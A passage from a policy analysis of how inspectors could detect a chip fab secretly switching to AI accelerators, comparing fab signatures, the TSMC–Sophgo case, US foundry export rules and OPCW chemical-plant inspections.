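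These constraints help least when a fab switches to another design on a mature node, which is also the change that a layout baseline cannot show. The length of the production cycle still helps, because every wafer has to go through it. In 2025 TSMC said that a three-nanometre wafer takes about four months to produce, and gave this as a reason why customers could not bring their orders forward. Wafers spend some of that time waiting, so an operator could shorten the cycle for a few of them by giving them priority at every tool. Doing the same for thousands would delay the declared products, and customers might notice.

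Suppose the example fab from the capacity calculation, which makes 36,720 wafers a month, assigns 500 of those each month to a prohibited accelerator. After four months, just before the first lot is finished, the fab contains about 2,000 prohibited wafers in 80 of its nearly 5,900 boxes. Those wafers carry about 120,000 unfinished accelerator dies. Inspectors who came once a month would have visited four times by then and had a good chance to stop the violation before it produced any usable chips, provided they could recognise a prohibited wafer among the permitted ones.

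The four months apply only to the first lot. Once the line is full, 500 more wafers come out every month, so a late discovery limits further production but does not bring back the wafers that have already left. Packaging adds more delay and may give inspectors another site to check.

### Cascades and fabs compared

An enrichment operator can sometimes change what a plant produces just by adjusting valves or changing the feed, much as a fab operator can by changing masks. But switching a fuel plant to weapons-grade uranium quickly and on a large scale would probably require new pipework.

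Restricting this flexibility would cost a fab far more than an enrichment plant. An enrichment operator could agree to remove or seal unnecessary connections at modest cost. But a contract chipmaker has to make whatever its customers order, and a fab that could not change masks could make only one product.

The fab's operator, however, has the disadvantage of slow production. The converted enrichment unit in the Princeton scenario makes a significant quantity in less than two days. At a fab, the preparations may be invisible, but the prohibited product then spends about four months in the building, in plain boxes, and becomes easier to identify as its layers accumulate.

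Hiding the switch from a visitor also takes more work at a fab than at an enrichment plant. A cascade operator can reset a valve in minutes and leave only traces of uranium behind. A fab operator can put the masks away just as fast, but must also hide hundreds or thousands of unfinished wafers. Staff could carry boxes of wafers to another building or store them under false labels. Each box moved would interrupt production, and wafers can deteriorate if they wait too long between certain steps.

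A state that expelled the inspectors and openly switched its fabs would still wait about four months for its first three-nanometre accelerator wafers, then longer for packaging and memory. That delay would help other governments.

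## Physical signs that a line is making AI accelerators

A prohibited wafer would spend about four months in a fab before it yielded a usable chip, so inspectors would have time to find it if they could recognise it. Notes to a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, describe AI chips and phone chips as "easily differentiated" by their high-bandwidth memory and matrix units, but predict that designs will change over time.

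Both signs appear in full only as the chip nears completion, so inspectors looking at half-processed wafers in the fab would have to rely on less specific ones, such as die size.

### Masks and the exposure field

The exposure field is the area a lithography machine prints in one exposure. On most current machines, the lens projects a strip 26 millimetres wide, and the machine sweeps it over a length of at most 33 millimetres by moving the mask and the wafer in sync. The largest field is therefore 26 × 33 = 858 square millimetres. The pattern on the mask is four times as long and four times as wide as its image, so a full field takes up 104 by 132 millimetres of a plate about 150 millimetres square. The rest of the plate is margin for handling and alignment.

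An accelerator die of about 800 square millimetres nearly fills the exposure field, so its mask carries one large pattern. Designers work close to this limit because signals travel faster and use less power within a die than between dies. A mask for a phone processor of about 100 square millimetres has room for eight copies, in two columns of four. The narrow strips between the copies, where a saw will later cut the wafer, would be easy to find in an image of the mask.

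The pattern on the masks is the earliest sign, since the masks exist before the line starts its first wafer. Mask shop staff and lithography engineers see it routinely. Inspectors may have more trouble seeing it, because a single particle on a mask can spoil every field it prints, and operators would resist opening the protective case. Inspectors might have to accept images from the fab's mask inspection machine, which the operator controls.

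A large pattern on a mask is not enough to identify an AI accelerator, because some server processors, network switches and graphics chips also have large dies. Nvidia's largest gaming chips measure roughly 600 to 750 square millimetres. An operator could hide a small prohibited die on a mask that mostly carries permitted ones. Chipmakers already put several designs on one mask to share the cost of trial runs, so a mixed mask would not be suspicious in itself.

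The newest extreme-ultraviolet machines print only half the usual field, 26 by 16.5 millimetres (429 square millimetres). Accelerator makers using them must make smaller dies or join two exposures, so the single large pattern may become less common.

### Counting the dies on a wafer

Once the fab has etched the first few layers, the grid of dies becomes visible on the wafer, and an inspector can count them. A common approximation for the number of whole dies $N$ of area $A$ on a wafer of diameter $d$ is

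$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, whose number is roughly the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

For a 300-millimetre wafer and dies of 800 square millimetres,

$$N \approx 88.4 - 23.6 \approx 64$$

and for dies of 100 square millimetres,

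$$N \approx 706.9 - 66.6 \approx 640$$

The larger die has eight times the area of the smaller one, but a wafer holds only a tenth as many, because 27 per cent of the wafer is lost at the rim instead of 9 per cent. Fabs also leave a few millimetres unused at the edge. If that margin is 3 millimetres, the counts fall to about 61 larger dies and 613 smaller ones, but an inspector could still tell the two apart.

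Wafers are stacked in a closed box, so staff would have to load one into an inspection tool. The inspector could then tell large dies from small ones without special skill by counting a row across the middle of the wafer, which has about a dozen large dies or about thirty small ones.

Counting dies would work best as a simple first filter. In the earlier example, a fab makes 36,720 wafers a month and secretly assigns 500 of them to an accelerator. If another 5 per cent, or 1,836 wafers, carry large permitted chips, counting dies would clear about 94 per cent of the wafers at once. Of the remaining 2,336, about one in five would be prohibited, so inspectors who treated every large die as a violation would be wrong about four times out of five.

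### Compute blocks under a microscope

An accelerator gets most of its speed from many copies of the same compute unit. The complete H100 design has 144 of these units in a regular array. An inspector looking for the array does not need to see individual transistors, which an optical microscope cannot resolve because they are much smaller than the wavelength of visible light.

The blocks are easiest to see after the transistors and first layers of wiring are in place, before thick power wiring covers much of the pattern. Fab engineers photograph wafers at this stage to look for defects, so the images probably exist already. Silicon transmits infrared light, so an inspector with an infrared camera may still be able to see the blocks through the back of a finished die. A laboratory can also strip the layers off one at a time, but this destroys the sample.

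Phone processors also contain matrix units, for tasks such as improving photographs and recognising speech, and their graphics sections consist of repeated units. These take up only part of a small die, so inspectors could tell phone processors from AI accelerators by measuring the share of the die that repeated blocks occupy. Server processors usually have fewer, larger cores surrounded by a lot of memory. Graphics processors would be the hardest to tell apart from AI accelerators, because a company's gaming chips and its accelerators often use closely related compute units.

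An inspector may also see a repeated block without knowing what it does. Sandia researchers tried to infer the purpose of unfamiliar equipment from its exterior and gave up, and an unfamiliar circuit presents much the same difficulty. Comparing a die with reference images of known accelerators is far easier. This would help inspectors if a state secretly resumed production of an old design, but not if it had developed a new one.

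### Electrical test of the finished wafer

To find out which AI accelerator dies work, technicians probe the finished dies with a test program that has to exercise the matrix units. An inspector who could read the program would learn what the chip is for, but access is limited to the designer and the test engineers, who may work for a separate company. Customers treat these programs as confidential, and an operator trying to deceive inspectors could show them a program for a different chip.

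The contacts on the die are harder to fake. In the H100's generation of HBM, each memory stack exchanges data through 1,024 connections. A die designed for five stacks therefore needs more than 5,000 data contacts, in dense bands along its edges. An inspector who sees these bands can tell that the die is meant for HBM before anyone attaches the memory. The bands would not distinguish an accelerator from the few network, programmable and scientific chips that also use HBM.

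### Packaging and final test

#### Interposers

Ordinary circuit boards cannot carry thousands of connections between a processor and its memory, so packaging plants often place both on an interposer, a thin slab with very fine wiring. An interposer that holds a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can be much larger than the area a lithography tool can expose at once, in which case its maker has to join several exposures.

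Interposers take up a lot of wafers. If each measures three exposure fields, or 2,574 square millimetres, the die-count formula gives about 14 per wafer, although it is less accurate for such large pieces. Suppose that half of the 30,000 dies from the 500 prohibited wafers work and that each goes into its own package. The operator then needs 15,000 interposers a month, which take about 1,070 wafers, roughly twice the number used for the prohibited processors. The operator would have to explain these wafers at a packaging plant that was supposed to be handling phone chips. Some network switches, programmable chips and server processors also need interposers.

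#### Attached memory

Packaging staff can see the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor until a lid covers them, and an inspector could find them afterwards with X-rays. An H100 uses five stacks, so a line making 15,000 similar accelerators a month would need 75,000 stacks. Inspectors could compare deliveries from the two or three HBM makers with the declared products. A state could undermine this check by stockpiling HBM before an agreement took effect.

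#### High-power test

An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, while a phone processor usually draws less than ten. A test station for accelerators therefore needs high-capacity power supplies and strong cooling. Inspectors would have to look at the stations themselves, because the site's electricity meter would be of little use. If each of the 15,000 chips spent an hour in test, about 21 would be running at any time, drawing about 15 kilowatts in total, a trivial amount for an industrial site. Large server and graphics processors also need several hundred watts, so the test equipment alone would not show that a line is making accelerators.

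Final test offers stronger evidence than physical signs, because an inspector can run the chip and time how fast it multiplies matrices. This is the closest counterpart to measuring the enrichment of the gas in a header pipe. But by then the chip is nearly ready to ship. An operator could also skip the test at the declared plant and test the chips in servers elsewhere.

### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

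A fab's owner has better access to the masks and wafers than any inspector is likely to get. TSMC nevertheless made dies that ended up in accelerators from Huawei, which had been under a strict American export ban since 2020.

The order came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to the Commerce Department that TSMC had made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which ordered them as if they were its own products and diverted them to Huawei in 2023 and 2024. TechSpot, citing two unnamed Reuters sources, reports that after sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Nobody seems to have published what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance.

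In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a finished Huawei Ascend 910B and, as TechInsights (2025) later confirmed, analysed both the package and the main die. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo. The product name alone would not have shown that TSMC made the die, because SMIC also makes Ascend processors. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo said it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and had complied with American export controls.

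The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated the quantity at up to two million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip* puts it at nearly three million. Assuming a round 100 dies per wafer, this would be 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, or roughly 800 to 1,200 full boxes.

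The United States put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025, Verdict reports. That April, two people familiar with the investigation said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters story carried by the South China Morning Post. The rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty fits an order worth $500 million. In August 2026, Moolenaar still described the penalty as potential and added that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

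The dies remained useful long after TSMC stopped supplying them. In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies and an older type of HBM in several samples of the next accelerator, the Ascend 910C (Bloomberg, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025).

The case is strong evidence that a prohibited product can pass through a well-run fab in very large numbers, but weaker evidence that the fab's owner could not recognise an accelerator. Sophgo developed AI chips itself, so an AI die among its orders would not have looked odd. The order was also illegal largely because of who would eventually use the chips, which examining them under a microscope cannot reveal. Under a treaty that banned accelerators whoever ordered them, TSMC's staff would have needed to determine only whether the chip was an accelerator, though they would still have needed a reason to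 check a paying customer's order.

TechInsights could identify the die because it had obtained a Huawei accelerator. If a government kept its prohibited chips in its own data centres, outsiders would have no sample to open.

### The American foundry rule as a working test

From October 2023, before the Sophgo case came to light, BIS, the American export-control agency, treated a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a "red flag" that the chipmaker had to investigate. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order a die just below that threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Even a foundry that did the packaging itself might not know how powerful the product was, because contracts may prohibit it from analysing the customer's design file, and performance is hard to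 judge from the file anyway.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule, reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies had to comply from 31 January 2025. They must presume that any logic chip from the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. The original rule gave three ways to overcome this presumption:

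- **A trusted designer.** BIS named 33 approved companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Other designers from Taiwan and certain countries, mostly American allies, could count as "authorized" if they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip outside China and other listed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If there is no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
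- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 companies on another list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The condition on HBM therefore has no effect before 2027, since 30 billion is the limit with or without it until then.

BIS defines a die's approximate transistor count as its area multiplied by the number of transistors the node can fit into a square millimetre, so nobody has to count them. On a given node, the limit of 30 billion transistors is therefore a limit on area. It corresponds to 300 square millimetres if the node fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, and to 150 if it fits 200 million. An accelerator die of 800 square millimetres is far above both values. A phone processor of 100 square millimetres is below both, but a large one on a very dense node could come close to the limit.

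BIS chose these measures because they can be checked. The foundry knows the node immediately, and it can work out the transistor total with the packager. The total covers all the dies in a package, so a designer can't avoid the limit by splitting a processor into smaller dies. But a foundry that ships bare dies must rely on others to report what goes into the package, which is why BIS cares so much about who does the packaging. The rule therefore depends as much on trust in particular companies as on physical evidence. The approved packagers include TSMC, which had made the Sophgo dies.

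#### Later changes

BIS corrected the licence requirement in February 2025, but in May the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in July 2026 that the foundry rule did not itself require licences and relied on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. In her view, foundries could again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries. Moolenaar called the legal position ambiguous and wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the foundry rule.

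BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and makes the presumption harder to overcome. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*, designers based in China and a wider set of countries, or with parent companies there, can now overcome it only if they are approved or authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. The presumption still depends on the node and the transistor count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the narrower routes for overcoming it among the main changes, but no new transistor limits.

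The amended rule quickly provided an example of false positives. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that foundries can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge a design's performance. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to several Chinese and other designers while it checked them. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule also affected chips for phones, consumer electronics and self-driving cars. TSMC has not confirmed this, and the number of shipments involved is not public.

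Export officials can tolerate such delays because they can release a permitted chip once its designer has proved what it is. An inspector accusing a state of breaking a treaty would instead need proof that a particular wafer is prohibited, which the foundry rule does not provide.

### Designs that blur the signs

The table gives typical cases, but some accelerators lack one or more of the usual features, and some permitted chips have most of them.

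| Product | Large die | Large area of matrix units | Large interposer | HBM | High power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional accelerator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerator made of small dies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerator without HBM | Usually | Yes | Usually not | No | Usually |
| Large graphics processor | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |
| Large server processor | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
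| Phone processor | No | No | No | No | No |

#### Chiplets

Designers increasingly divide a processor into smaller dies, called chiplets, and join them in the package. They have a commercial reason, since smaller dies have better yields. AMD's MI300X accelerator contains eight compute dies of about 115 square millimetres each. A wafer holds about 550 of these dies, so it would look like a wafer of phone chips to an inspector counting dies. Yet if every die worked, it would supply the compute dies for nearly 70 accelerators, about as many as a wafer of large dies.

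The transistor count of one die would mislead an inspector in the same way. At 150 million transistors per square millimetre, each compute die has about 17 billion, well under the American limit, but the eight together have 138 billion. An inspector could find the dense compute units with a microscope, and the finished assembly would be hard to miss at the packaging plant. Splitting the processor therefore hides it best in the fab, where inspectors would check for line reassignment.

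#### Accelerators without HBM

Some designers avoid HBM by keeping data in memory on the processor die, or by using the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. The American company Cerebras builds an accelerator from almost an entire wafer, with its memory spread among the compute units. A check for HBM would miss this chip, but an inspector would easily notice its size on the wafer. In 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a data-centre accelerator that uses graphics memory.

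Accelerators without HBM are often better suited to running AI models than to training them, because training usually needs more memory and faster access to it. An agreement aimed only at training might allow some of these accelerators. But if HBM became the legal test, states would have a strong reason to develop alternatives to it.

#### Graphics and server processors

Large server processors would cause many alarms when inspectors counted dies, but the inspectors could dismiss most of these alarms after looking at the compute blocks. Graphics processors are a more serious problem because gamers use them to draw images and AI developers use the same cards to run models. A state that could not make accelerators might stockpile gaming cards instead, accepting slower memory and slower connections between chips.

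The treaty drafters' claim holds up well for the two kinds of chip they compare, AI chips and phone chips. A conventional accelerator differs from a phone processor in every column of the table, and an inspector could see one of those differences within weeks of the fab starting work on the wafer. The claim is much less convincing for a fab that also makes large graphics processors, or for a state that designs its accelerators to avoid detection by inspectors.

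An inspector could measure quite precisely how fast a finished graphics processor multiplies matrices on a test bench. Whether the chip was prohibited would depend on the limit in the treaty's definition of an AI chip, which the drafters have not yet written.

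## How chemical weapons inspectors handle plants that switch products

Many chemical plants switch products about as readily as a fab does. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague have visited chemical plants since the late 1990s to monitor compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's 193 members have renounced chemical weapons but keep their civilian chemical industries.

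In a multipurpose plant, workers load a vessel with ingredients, let them react, drain the product, clean the vessel and start on something else. One batch may be a dye and the next a pesticide. The vessels and pumps stay in place while the ingredients and operating instructions change, much as masks and recipes change in a fab. A cascade is more limited, because it processes only uranium and the operator can change only the enrichment level. A volume from National Academies Press notes that multipurpose equipment and flexible piping would let operators reconfigure some chemical plants "easily and quickly" to make weapons.

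OPCW inspectors have a clearer definition of what to look for than fab inspectors would, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lists specific compounds, which a laboratory can identify from a small sample. But they have less time, since a chemical batch typically takes hours or days to make and an advanced wafer takes months.

### What a plant has to declare

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and their closest precursors, which have almost no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains those it makes in bulk. The threshold for declaring a chemical is much lower for the more dangerous ones. For Schedule 3, states have to declare a plant if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical a year, according to Acts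 Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

Most declared sites fall under none of these lists and count as "other chemical production facilities". The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to declare a site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons.

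The state declares the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants on it, and its output within a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. It does not have to supply a floor plan or process diagram, or announce modifications in advance as an enrichment operator must. A site in the middle of the range could make another hundred tonnes without making its declaration incorrect.

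Schedule 2 declarations are more useful. The *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's National Authority for the CWC require operators to state whether a Schedule 2 plant is dedicated to one product or multipurpose, and to give its production capacity where applicable. Inspectors therefore know before they arrive which of these plants can switch products.

Some plants escape declaration. *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons*, from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, points out that modular equipment lets manufacturers make small batches to order, and that a factory's output can fall just below the reporting thresholds.

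### Which plants get a visit

In its annual report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 facilities open to inspection in 80 countries. Inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections that year and 200 in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The notice periods and time limits in the table come from *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* in the US Code of Federal Regulations. The average gap is the number of facilities divided by the number of inspections in 2024.

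| Type of facility | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Average gap | Notice | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 11 | 2.5 years | 24 hours (72 for a first visit) | Set for each facility |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 49 | 5.5 years | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 10 | 37 years | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other | 4,441 | 137 | 130 | 32 years | 120 hours | 24 hours |

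The OPCW therefore concentrates on plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. This makes sense if cheating starts at plants that already have those chemicals, but the plants most like a general-purpose fab are mostly in the bottom row.

The OPCW selects Schedule 3 and other facilities for inspection at random. For the other facilities, the treaty weights the selection to give a fair geographical spread and to reflect what the OPCW knows about each site. According to the OPCW (2011), a conference of member states also wanted inspectors to visit more of the plants that matter most to the convention.

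The treaty also limits how many inspections a state receives. If it has declared $n$ sites in these two categories together, the yearly maximum is

$$\min(3 + 0.05\,n,\; 20)$$

A state with 100 sites can receive 8 inspections a year, and one with 340 can receive 20. A state with 1,000 sites can also receive only 20, enough for 2 per cent of its sites. The rule spreads the burden among states but gives plants in the states with the largest chemical industries the lowest chance of a visit.

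If every facility in the bottom row were equally likely to be chosen, each would have about a 3 per cent chance of an inspection in any year and a 27 per cent chance over ten years. The OPCW could not come close to inspecting all of them every year. The 137 visits in 2024 took 1,141 inspector-days, or about 8 each, so 4,441 visits would take about 37,000 inspector-days. The OPCW used 2,223 inspector-days for all its industry inspections that year. A chip agreement would start with a much shorter list, because only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips.

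### From the briefing to the samples

An inspection begins with a briefing from staff on the site, its products and the basic chemistry. The inspectors then tour the plant and compare it with the declaration. At the "other" facilities they concentrate on units that make the declared chemicals, particularly those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. They check that the declared activities are real and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical.

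Inspectors can check whether the equipment suits the declared products. Unusually strong containment or ventilation would need an explanation, but it may be innocent, since makers of very potent drugs also need such protection. The plant's layout matters less than in design information verification. The OPCW (2015) report template for inspectors has spaces for the site's area, working hours and main products, but calls for a site diagram only "when judged valuable".

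#### Batch and shipping records

Inspectors can use records to find out what a vessel was making before they arrived. A batch record typically gives the product, ingredients, vessel and time, and inspectors can compare it with purchases, stocks and shipping documents. Suppose a plant logs 40 batches that each use 2 tonnes of an ingredient, but its purchases and stocks show that it used 90 tonnes. The operator would have to account for the other 10 tonnes, which could have gone into waste, unrecorded sales or an undeclared product.

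At the "other" facilities, however, inspectors may see records only if they and the inspected state agree that this would help. An operator can also falsify records, though a convincing forgery has to match the documents of suppliers and customers.

#### Sampling and analysis

Inspectors can take samples and analyse them on site to check that no undeclared scheduled chemicals are present. The OPCW's briefing guidelines list waste analysis for the same purpose. If the results are unclear, inspectors can send samples to an outside laboratory, but at the "other" facilities they need the state's consent.

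Chemical traces can survive long after production or storage has ended. In August 2025, eight months after Syria's former government fell, inspectors took a sample at a site that may have belonged to its weapons programme. The sample tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. But a trace is not always enough to close a case. Inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in 2018, and six years later they still lacked the information they needed.

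Testing for scheduled chemicals also misses toxic substances that are not on the lists. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. Epibatidine is not scheduled, but the OPCW counts any toxic chemical used to kill as a chemical weapon. The convention's lists make inspectors' work easier, but they do not cover everything the convention prohibits.

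#### Managed access

To protect plant owners' trade secrets, the convention lets the state manage what inspectors see. Staff can cover displays, put away sensitive papers and log off computers. They can also restrict an analysis to whether a scheduled chemical is present, so inspectors do not learn the rest of a product's composition. If inspectors want to see another part of the site to clear up an ambiguity, they have to negotiate how much access they get.

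The restriction on analysis is the cleverest of these protections because it lets inspectors answer their question while revealing little else. It works only when they can use an instrument to get a yes-or-no answer. A treaty on AI chips would need a similarly precise definition before inspectors could use such a test.

### What the inspections find and miss

The 200 inspections in 2024 produced no "uncertainties", but 11 raised issues that needed further attention. After another 108, or just over half, inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Because of errors in the declarations, inspectors also arrived at three facilities that were not open to inspection.

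These results suggest that routine visits are good at correcting paperwork. They are much weaker evidence of how well inspectors would detect a hidden batch, because it may be that no plant was cheating or that one-day visits rarely uncover cheating.

Sampling could help distinguish the two possibilities, but the OPCW seldom uses it. From 2015 to 2024, inspectors took samples in 55 of 1,923 inspections, or about 3 per cent. They did so in 11 of 241 inspections in 2015, none in 2021 or 2022, and 6 of 200 in 2024. The treaty makes sampling optional at the "other" facilities, and a 24-hour visit leaves little time for it.

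The five-day notice period is another weakness because it may give an operator time to finish a prohibited batch, ship it and clean the vessel. In 2024, OPCW members discussed an "increase in notification days", which could make it even harder to surprise operators. A fab operator with months of unfinished wafers on the line would benefit much less from five days' warning, unless staff could move the wafers elsewhere.

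Syria again shows that items can disappear when inspectors are delayed. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base and thought they might count as chemical weapons. It asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place, but security problems delayed the visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The officials have promised to investigate.

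Syria's original declaration, made under the previous government, was a more serious failure. Syria later amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six more warfare agents. Of the 26 problems the OPCW had raised about it since 2014, 19 were still open in March 2026. As in the nuclear record, the most important omissions were ones that routine visits to declared plants are poorly suited to find.

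### Challenge inspections and other remedies

Any member of the convention that suspects secret activity can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other state has no right to refuse. No state requested one in 2024, and none appears ever to have done so.

The OPCW's staff cannot fill this gap. In March 2026 the director-general called the allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but said his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". The states involved were discussing the matter among themselves under the convention. A government that requests a challenge inspection has to accuse another openly and may have to reveal its intelligence. It also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

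Governments have been more willing to pay for additional routine inspections. The OPCW carried out 241 a year before the pandemic, and plans 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India (2025) described the 2027 figure as a return to the previous level, not an increase. Even if all 41 additional visits went to the "other" facilities, the average gap between inspections there would fall only from 32 years to 25. The director-general has warned that travel costs, restrictions in some countries and poor security could prevent inspectors from completing the 2026 plan.

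The OPCW saves some travel by combining inspections, and it made 54 such trips in 2024. The National Academies Press volume argues that because inspectors can monitor only a small share of plants, export controls are critical to limiting the capacity available for weapons.

Governments can also compare trade declarations, but the current data are poor. In 2024 the OPCW examined 807 declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold and found discrepancies in 567 of them, or 70 per cent. Most are presumably bookkeeping differences, but an inspector looking for a diverted shipment would have to pick it out from among them.

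### The Uppsala proposal for an AI inspectorate

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* proposes using the OPCW as a model for inspecting AI. In this paper from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari present ideas from a two-day research event in April 2026. They consider what inspections an AI treaty would need and leave aside whether one is politically achievable.

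A study examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used inspectors from an international institution in 4.9 per cent. Treaties among many states used international inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that a multilateral AI treaty would need an international inspectorate. The figures do not show which arrangements caught more violations.

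The new body would be modelled on the OPCW as an institution, especially in how it involves industry. Its technical design would be closer to that of the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban, which runs a worldwide network of sensors. It would start with continuous monitoring, using data on electricity grids, semiconductor exports and cloud computing, along with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important facilities and follow up anomalies or requests from member states.

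The proposal also addresses the problem of challenge inspections going unused. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make a public accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful ally. This is plausible but probably incomplete, since the chemical weapons procedure seems to have gone unused against states without powerful allies too. Even with automatic triggers, governments would have to agree on the thresholds beforehand and let the inspectors in afterwards.

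Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the comparison. AI companies pay experts far more than the OPCW does, and AI changes too quickly for inspection rules to stay fixed for decades. They also contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of processors that can train a medical model or produce a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which is harder than detecting a substance.

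The proposal's only reference to chip production is to semiconductor export data. It does not claim that OPCW methods would work in a fab, and it includes no procedure for inspecting one. Its automatic triggers would respond to the use of computing power, after the chips had left the factory. Export data could reveal unexpected shipments abroad, but not a reassigned production line whose chips stayed in the country where they were made.

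## What an inspection scheme for declared fabs could detect

A chemical weapons inspector with a sample and the right instrument can identify a listed compound regardless of the plant's design. Proposals for inspecting chip fabs also include evidence beyond the floor plan, such as production counts and sample chips, but they give much less detail on how an inspector would recognise a prohibited wafer or how a fab could allow the check without exposing its secrets.

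### Published proposals

Baker would combine design information verification (DIV) with output and perimeter monitoring, short-notice inspections on random dates, and tips from staff. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a state that wanted to use many AI chips in secret, and tentatively rates the system as highly reliable.

Checks for hidden machines or missing output would not detect a production line reassigned from phone chips to accelerators. The perimeter check would still help, but only if the person who opened a box of wafers could tell the two apart.

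Other proposals focus on how much a fab makes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. It says a cheating state would probably conceal manufacturing capacity, and a layout check is well suited to finding hidden capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that countries might evaluate each other's chip designs and test the chips that fabs produce, mainly to confirm that the chips have the agreed security features.

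Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, come closest to addressing reassignment. They suggest that inspectors could check that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips, or that it makes only authorised designs. The second check would detect a line that switched from phone chips to accelerators, which the first could miss. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for fab inspections as "medium", which means real-world use would take significant effort. They give periodic inspections of data centres their highest rating.

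Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more optimistic and classes physical inspection, including at fabs, as deployable now. But the evidence for this rating comes mostly from data centres and nuclear plants. An inspector in a data centre mainly counts chips and reads serial numbers, while one in a fab would have to interpret the pattern on a half-made wafer, so the lower rating seems the better guide. Ansari also describes a proposal to base production controls on Good Manufacturing Practice, the rules under which drug makers document every batch. Such rules would give inspectors detailed lot records, but they would still need to check that the records were true.

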